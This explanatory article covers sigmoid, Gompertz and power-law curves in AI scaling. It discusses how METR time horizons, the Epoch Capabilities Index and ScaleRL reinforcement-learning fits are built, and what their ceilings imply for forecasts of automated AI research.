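# Saturating growth curves in AI scaling and forecasts of automated AI research

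## What saturating curves are and why forecasters of AI fit them

A saturating curve rises and then flattens towards a limit. The most familiar kind is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential, passes an inflection point where growth stops speeding up, and then slows as it approaches a ceiling, or asymptote, that it does not pass. The total number of cases in an epidemic usually follows a sigmoid because each patient infects others until few people remain to infect.

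Forecasters of artificial intelligence fit saturating curves to the performance of AI models, and some use these curves in models that predict when AI will automate AI research. One reason is that many measures of AI, such as the percentage of exam questions a model answers correctly, have a maximum that an exponential would soon exceed. The other is the general observation that nothing grows for ever, which has become a slogan in debates about AI, "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, accepts the slogan as technically true but objects that one can't tell from it when growth will slow.

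Many graphs in this field have compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out, on the horizontal axis. Training compute is the number used to produce one model. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a third of the operations, their effective compute triples even if they buy no new chips. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to ten, with considerable uncertainty about each factor.

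### Four curves and their parameters

An exponential grows by the same factor in every equal stretch of time:

$$y(t) = y_0\,e^{kt}$$

Here $y_0$ is the starting value and $k$ the growth rate. The quantity doubles every $0.69/k$ units of time, and it has no ceiling.

The logistic, the standard formula for a sigmoid, adds one. Exponential growth means that $y$ changes at the rate $ky$. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out, subtracting a second term, $ky^2/K$, turns this into logistic growth with a plateau at $K$. While $y$ stands at 1% of $K$, the second term removes only 1% of the growth. At half of $K$ it removes half, and at $K$ it removes all of it. Written as a function of time, the curve is

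$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_m)}}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $k$ the steepness (and also the early growth rate) and $t_m$ the time of the inflection point, which always lies at half the ceiling. Changing $t_m$ slides the whole curve left or right. The slowdown is a mirror image of the take-off.

The Gompertz curve drops that symmetry:

$$y(t) = K \exp\!\left(-e^{-c(t - t_i)}\right)$$

Again $K$ is the ceiling, $c$ governs the slope and $t_i$ is the time of the inflection point, which comes at 36.8% of the ceiling, earlier than the logistic's 50%. Benjamin Gompertz introduced the idea in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age. *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017) reports that by the 1920s forecasters were applying the curve to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars. The choice of formula matters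 when growth has just begun to slow, because the final level is then twice the present one on a logistic curve and about 2.7 times the present one on a Gompertz curve.

The curves in this table all start at 1 with the same growth rate, at which the exponential doubles every year. The logistic and Gompertz curves both have a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
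| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 36.0 |

The exponential and the logistic differ by 3% after two years, which ordinary scatter in the data would easily hide, but by a factor of 11 after ten years.

A power law that levels off is the usual choice for training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better, so the curve falls and its limit is a floor:

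$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is compute (or model size, or the amount of data). $E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain however large $C$ became. $A$ sets how much removable loss there is above the floor, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that loss shrinks as $C$ grows. Returns diminish from the start, so the curve has no inflection point and no S shape. For language models $\alpha$ is often small, as the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so very large increases in compute can produce modest reductions in loss.

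Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give a version with numbers. They reconstructed data from a well-known 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind and refitted its formula, which has separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of tokens $D$ (the word fragments it trains on):

$$L(N, D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

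For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Increasing both parameters and data tenfold, which takes roughly a hundred times the compute, lowers the loss to about 1.89. The original study estimated the floor at 1.69, and the gap between the two estimates is larger than the improvement from the hundredfold increase in compute.

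### Three kinds of fit

These formulas appear on very different graphs, and a ceiling means something different on each.

The most controlled graphs show the performance of a single training method against compute or data. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For a fixed model and fixed training data, they described the share of problems solved, $R$, as a function of compute:

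$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time. $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ the ceiling, $B$ the steepness, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the method reaches half of its total gain. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run closely predicted the results when the run continued to 100,000.

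Other fits plot the performance of each period's best models against time. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models by release date. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The fit put the inflection point in June 2025, a result that was sharply disputed. A fit against date combines the effects of everything that changed over the period, including budgets, chips, data and training methods, and nobody can rerun the history with some of these held fixed. METR, the evaluation organisation that collected the data, had already warned in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the early part of a logistic looks very similar to an exponential. It considered a plateau essentially impossible to predict without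 signs of levelling off.

Forecasts of automated research also need a curve that relates the share of research tasks AI can do to its capability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models this share as a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute. A steepness parameter determines the factor by which effective compute must grow to lift the share from 50% to 73%, and METR allows that factor to range from about 4.5 to about 67. METR chose the logistic because it is the simplest formula that keeps a share between 0 and 1. The curve is a fit only in a loose sense, because METR describes the parameter values as educated guesses and doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, when AI automated so little research.

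A ceiling on one of these graphs does not apply to another. The best training method that Khatri and colleagues examined levelled off at 61% correct on a set of mathematics problems. That figure is not a limit on next year's best model or an estimate of the fraction of a researcher's job that AI can do.

### Three reasons a curve flattens

Scores sometimes level off because they are close to the test's maximum. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports curves fitted to the best score to date on several benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. The fitted ceiling was 94% for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was 104%, which is above the maximum possible score. That fit used ten data points and showed no levelling off below the maximum. Researchers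 call a test saturated once the best models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) applies a similar definition to 60 benchmarks.

One method can also reach its limit while the field as a whole keeps improving. Khatri and colleagues found different ceilings for different training methods, and doing the last step of the model's calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. It would have been wrong to treat 52% as the limit of reinforcement learning, because it reflected a flaw in one recipe. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about the airspeed record, where propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved, reached their limits and were replaced.

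Growth can also level off because the technology as a whole has reached a limit, and no available method does better at a price anyone will pay. According to Astral Codex Ten, airspeed eventually leveled off at about 3,500 km/h because the last type of engine had reached its limit and there was too little economic or political will to develop another. Genewein and colleagues expect some kind of friction to bend AI's growth into an S-curve too, but write that the point at which this will begin is unknown.

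Only the last of these would justify a forecast that AI progress is about to end, and a flat test score is not evidence for it. Take a test made up entirely of tasks that need one hour of a person's time, and suppose that each new model has four times the time horizon of the one before. METR's formula for the success rate, with its steepness set to 1, then gives these scores:

| Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
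|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 94% |
| 64 hours | 98.5% |

The scores follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The last model gains only about 4 points, where earlier ones gained 30, and a few faulty questions would be enough to hide that gain. Yet the time horizon has grown 256-fold without slowing. The graph of scores would look nearly the same if the time horizon had stopped growing at 16 hours. Real tests have this weakness because each covers a limited range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives this limited range as the reason they saturate quickly.

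### Automated AI research and the development cycle

Automated AI research means AI systems improving AI by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

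Forecasts did not include this loop at first. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much effective compute it would take to train a human brain and gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI. Later models, such as Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, divided AI research into many tasks and moved the date earlier as those tasks were automated, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts.

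In such models, a more capable AI automates a larger share of research, research goes faster, effective compute grows faster, and capability rises again. The assumed ceiling on the automated share strongly affects how much research can speed up. If AI's tasks take almost no time and people must still do the rest, research speeds up by a factor of $1/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the automated share, so automating half the tasks doubles the speed. A ceiling of 95% caps the speedup at 20, and one of 99% caps it at 100. Forecasters could not tell those two ceilings apart using data from a time when AI does half the work. In METR's simple model, the share approaches 100% but never reaches it. The more detailed AI Futures Model, on which METR based its own, sets the default ceiling of its logistic curve for coding at 105%, so that coding becomes fully automated at a definite level of capability. METR calls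 the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

The development cycle is the time from starting work on a model to having its successor ready, including research, training and testing. Faster research shortens the cycle, but only down to the time the remaining steps require. Ord calls the time for one trip round such a loop the "generation time", and proves that if it has a fixed minimum, capability cannot rise towards infinity at a finite date, as it does in some continuous models. Capability may still grow faster than any exponential. A forecast of shorter cycles therefore depends on two assumed limits, the maximum share of work that can be automated and the minimum length of the cycle.

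Companies have tied commitments to these quantities. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, happening in one year. Experts disagree about how far progress could accelerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance of six years' progress happening in two, in scenarios where AI already outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

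Saturating curves that fit the same data almost equally well can give very different extrapolations, even in controlled experiments where the formula is known. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed artificial training data and found two power laws that level off and come within 1% of the best possible fit. When the curves were extended to 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 75. On four real datasets from published work, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's answer differed by factors of between 14 and 146. Forecasters of automated research have to judge how far beyond its data to trust such a curve, and how much to rely on a ceiling that nobody has yet observed.

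## Choosing what to measure: bounded scores, time horizons and composite indices

Test scores flatten near 100% even when models keep improving steadily, but a change of scale can remove the flattening. Suppose three successive models score 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The gains shrink from 5 points to 2.5, but the share of wrong answers halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. The odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) are 9 to 1, 19 to 1 and 39 to 1, so they roughly double at each step.

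On a scale of the logarithm of the odds, the three scores become 2.20, 2.94 and 3.66, which are almost evenly spaced. This is the logistic curve run backwards. If a success rate $p$ follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, steepness $k$ and an inflection point at $t_m$, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,(t - t_m)$$

which is a straight line with no ceiling.

The conversion assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model would score only 98%, and the odds measured against that ceiling become 11, 32 and 195 to 1, so progress that looked steady now appears to accelerate sharply. Luck also affects the odds more near the top. On a 200-question test, 97.5% means five wrong answers. Two fewer errors would raise the odds from 39 to 66 and two more would cut them to 28, though either change would move the score by only one point. Log-odds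 correct the shape of the graph, but they cannot replace the hard questions that a saturated test lacks. Two open-ended measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, are designed to address this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale.

### METR's time horizon

To compute a time horizon, METR needs to know how long each task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the original suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes about three seconds. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run much faster, takes eight hours. METR timed professionals with about five years' experience on average on most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's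 length. For 21 tasks, it relied on its researchers' estimates.

AI agents, meaning models equipped with software tools, then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. METR counts each run as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $\beta$ the steepness of the curve and $h$ the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average steepness is roughly 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with that steepness and a two-hour horizon would have these success rates:

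| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The agent would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That agrees with the original study, in which 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The line's slope gives a doubling time, originally about seven months. Each agent's success rate follows a saturating curve between 0 and 100%, but the horizon depends only on where that curve lies along the axis of task lengths, and a better model's curve can always lie further to the right.

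A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

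A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. For some kinds of work the measure fails because task length does little to predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which ought to track the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate. METR's cross-domain study excluded a dataset from its main analysis if, for more than half the models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

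### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI does without human times. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, which assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows a logistic curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that is low when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard questions. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The fitting program adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared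 if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

The next table combines capability estimates from the study with two invented tests, which have difficulties of 1.0 and 2.5 and a slope of 3.

| Model | Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 86% | 6% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 98% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 61% |

The last two models score almost the same on the easy test but differ on the hard one, and the fit uses both tests. As with time horizons, every curve in the method levels off, but a model's position along those curves has no maximum.

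The units are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the published index uses different anchors, 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, so ten points are half the gap between those two models. To give the scale some meaning, Ho and colleagues related it to METR's horizons and found that a horizon in minutes is roughly $\exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$, with an $R^2$ of 0.85. The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Under this relation, a linear rise in capability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

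The method has its own weaknesses. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in the index without adding information. A single number also hides specialisation, as when Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because nearly all the scores on them come from the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues also found that, in simulated data, the method detected a sudden doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months, but with an average false-positive rate of 38%.

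### When a suite runs out of hard tasks

An open-ended scale still needs tasks that the best models fail. Imagine a suite whose longest tasks are 30 jobs of ten hours each, and estimate a model's horizon from those jobs alone, with the steepness fixed at 0.6:

| Jobs completed, of 30 | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 | 10 hours |
| 18 | 16 hours |
| 24 | 50 hours |
| 27 | 127 hours |
| 29 | 489 hours |
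| 30 | no finite estimate |

Three more successes in the middle of the range raise the estimate from 10 to 16 hours. Two more near the top nearly quadruple it, and one more after that removes any upper limit. This is another form of the problem with the 97.5% score.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had human completion times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The new mix of tasks also changed the estimates for earlier models and the growth trend. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

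The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left METR little basis for an upper bound. The estimate was double that of the best model two months earlier, and Lee could not say whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) places it at the upper edge of the range, roughly 16 hours. METR posted a notice with that entry that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the result is best read as "at least 16 hours".

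In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that the suite was exhausted only at the 50% level, and that requiring 80% or 95% success would leave plenty of headroom. He is right about 80%, but the headroom would not last long. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reaches the same limit 2.3 doublings later, which is about ten months at 131 days per doubling. METR says that measuring much higher success levels would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

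METR extended the suite again on 20 November 2026 with the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and that others are more open-ended, including tests of judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The models fail some of the new tasks, which the fit requires, but most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

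METR (2026), in a note by Alexander Barry, found that random errors in human task times probably inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. Such errors flatten the fitted curve, so for a model that succeeds at nearly every task in the suite, the curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. One correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and might affect the doubling time.

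### The October 2026 reanalysis

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They took as their baseline a variant of METR's method in which all models share one steepness, because it predicted better than the original on 11 of 12 measures. Their Model 1 replaces the straight line in log time with a flexible curve $f$ that can bend but never fall:

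$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = a_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $a_j$ is the ability of model $j$. All 26 models share the same $f$, so it works as a conversion table from human time to difficulty for AI.

Model 2 adds that two tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. It gives task $i$ a difficulty of its own,

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the human time, $\xi$ a deviation shared by all tasks in the same family $F(i)$, and $\varepsilon_i$ a deviation peculiar to the task. It also allows for the fact that repeated runs mostly agree. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, and in fact 83% were. Six runs of one task therefore contain much less information than single runs of six tasks.

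To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, rotating through all five. Two of their four scores measured the accuracy of the predicted probabilities as a whole, and the other two measured the accuracy of the horizons near 50% and near 80%. They applied each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both new methods beat the baseline in all 12 comparisons. The advantage comes mainly from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models it is too small to distinguish from chance.

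The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The horizons of several GPT-4-era models change substantially, some to values outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, but the three methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and when they rescaled Model 2's ability scores to minutes, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.996).

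The data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the relation between task length and difficulty should stay straight beyond that. If difficulty hardly rises between, say, one-week and one-month tasks, time horizons will rise sharply while ability grows at its usual pace. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons will appear to plateau. The extended suite includes tasks in this range, but their human completion times are mostly estimates, so a bend in the trend there could come from the tasks rather than from a change in AI progress.

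### Clean tasks and real work

The most common objection to time horizons is that the tasks are tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between the tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgments. No task involves other people or agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample.

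METR accepts much of this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real labour and compares its human testers to new hires or outside contractors, who lack an experienced employee's context. On a set of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers, and the AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. METR also found that measured performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours.

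METR defends its growth trend by comparing messier and cleaner tasks. It scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and changing conditions. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. If time horizons on real work are shorter by a constant factor, they still grow as fast as METR reports, but each milestone comes later. A factor of ten would delay each milestone by 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling. If the factor grew over time, METR's reported growth rate would be too high. METR's test can't rule this out because it included only tasks that a program could score.

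### Choosing a measure

The scale a forecaster chooses can determine whether growth appears to be slowing. Over the same years, time horizons grew exponentially, capability on the scale of Ho and colleagues rose roughly linearly, and scores on individual tests followed sigmoids. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each extra unit would represent the same amount of improvement, so nobody can establish that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". This argument is strong against claims about capability in general but weaker against forecasts of something definite, such as when agents will complete half of a stated set of month-long tasks.

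A score on one test is the right measure for a question about that test, and it is cheap and easy to check. Forecasters should fit it as log-odds, allow for faulty questions, and stop relying on it once only a handful of errors separate the best models. For forecasts of automated research, time horizons have the advantage of measuring tasks by how long people take to do them, and METR's tasks include machine-learning research. However, time horizons are expensive to extend and provide little evidence about other fields.

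The ECI suits comparisons over many years and across many kinds of test, and it can keep rising after any single benchmark saturates. But it has no natural unit, and converting it into hours reintroduces the uncertainty in METR's figures for how long tasks take people. Any measure's trend also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2.

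Using time horizons also requires choosing a success rate. The 50% level has the best data. The 80% level is closer to what an employer would need before handing over a task, and models take longer to reach the limit of what the task suite can measure at that level.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's fitting rule and leaves out every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, where the task suite no longer gives reliable estimates. This also discards the most recent evidence on whether growth has sped up or slowed. Standard statistical methods allow such a model to be entered as "at least 16 hours", which would keep the part of the measurement that METR can support.

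## Fitting a saturating curve to performance against compute and data

The best test of how well a fitted curve predicts performance is an experiment controlled by one team, which can hold the model and the data fixed, add compute, and check whether the later scores fall on the curve. Khatri and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour) and produced a training recipe called ScaleRL.

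### Fitting the ScaleRL curve

Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 of the problems, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. The share of correct answers is the pass rate $R$, which starts at $R_0$. Rearranged slightly, the team's formula gives the fraction of the reachable gain that a run has achieved after $C$ GPU-hours:

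$$\frac{R - R_0}{A - R_0} = \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

As before, $A$ is the ceiling, $B$ the steepness and $C_{\text{mid}}$ the midpoint, where the fraction is one half.

Before fitting, the team dropped the data from the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems. The pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly during that period, and in less stable runs it often stalls for a while. Fitting the ceiling, midpoint and steepness all at once is difficult, so the team tried every ceiling from 45% to 80% in steps of half a percentage point, each with 100 midpoints between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. For each of these 7,100 pairs, a standard program found the best steepness, and the team kept the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

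The team trained the same recipe three times to measure how much the fitted ceiling varies by chance. It varied by at most 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so they treated differences of less than 2 points (0.02) between recipes as noise. This margin covers only variation between runs, and the formula itself could be wrong, so they also fitted the curve to the first part of a run and used it to predict the rest.

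Their largest test ran for 100,000 GPU-hours. A fit to the stretch from 1,500 to 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 64.5%, a steepness of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 hours, and the scores from the second half of the run fell close to the extended curve. With those parameters, the run gains as follows:

| Multiple of midpoint compute | GPU-hours | Share of reachable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2,727 | 9% |
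| 1/2 | 5,455 | 24% |
| 1 | 10,909 | 50% |
| 2 | 21,818 | 76% |
| 4 | 43,636 | 91% |
| 8 | 87,272 | 97% |

The first doubling after the midpoint adds 26% of the reachable gain and the third adds only 6%.

By the same arithmetic, the run had 93% of its reachable gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The curve therefore predicted that the pass rate would rise by at most about 3 percentage points over the second half, which is not much more than the 2-point margin. The shorter runs were similar. In a typical one, the team fitted the first 8,000 hours and predicted the next 8,000, over which the fitted curve climbs from 90% to 97% of the gain. These tests are good evidence that a stable run will keep flattening once it has begun to flatten, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have found the ceiling from the early part of the run.

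An invented example shows why the early part of the curve is so uninformative. Two runs start from a pass rate of zero. One has a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 1.7. The other has a ceiling of 80%, a steepness of 1.56 and a midpoint 37% later.

| Compute (first run's midpoint = 1) | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 51.4% |
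| 4 | 54.8% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

Up to the first run's midpoint, the two curves never differ by more than half a point, which ordinary noise would hide. They differ by more than 5 points at twice the midpoint and by 17 at eight times the midpoint. So data that stop at the midpoint can't determine the ceiling, even if the curve fits them closely.

### Sigmoid or power law

Forecasters of training loss usually fit a power law that levels off. For a pass rate, that curve would be

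$$R = A - \frac{D}{C^{B}}$$

where $D$ is a constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the 100,000-hour run as well. Using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%, although the run was levelling off near 65%. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours, the ceiling fell to 74%. The power law found the right level only when they restricted it to late data, such as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 hours. The sigmoid gave 64.5% from either starting point, and 65.5% when they fitted it to the entire run.

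The two formulas are nearly the same far above the midpoint, where $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$ is small. Since $1/(1+x)$ is close to $1-x$ for small $x$, the sigmoid is approximately a power law there. They differ at lower compute. At 1,500 hours the fitted sigmoid has reached only 3% of its total gain and each doubling of compute still adds more than the last, whereas on a power law each doubling always adds less than the last. To follow data that climb steadily through the middle of the range, a power law needs a small exponent, which puts the fitted ceiling far above the data.

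The comparison somewhat favors the sigmoid, because the team's grid only included ceilings up to 80% and so could not have returned 100%. The best value, 64.5%, was well inside the grid, so the limit did not produce it. But on a run that ended earlier, the same limit could make a poorly determined ceiling look reasonable. Anyone who fits such a curve should report the range of ceilings allowed and check whether the fitted ceiling is at the edge of that range.

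### A ceiling for each recipe

The ceiling of 64.5% belongs to one model trained in one way. Khatri and colleagues changed parts of the recipe and fitted a new curve each time:

| Recipe | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Smaller batches (512 instead of 768) | 60.5% | 2,818 |
| Larger batches (2,048) | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Longer outputs (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 64.5% | 11,272 |
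| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Longer outputs raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, more than the error margin, but moved the midpoint more than four times further out. The recipe with longer outputs was behind early in training, so a team that compared the two recipes only on short runs would have kept the worse one. The fitted ceiling is useful mainly because it can prevent that mistake. The larger model used a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to pass the 8-billion-parameter model's best performance.

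The effect of a single change can depend on the rest of the recipe. The numerical-precision fix raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the team's method. When the team removed it from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but the larger model did worse.

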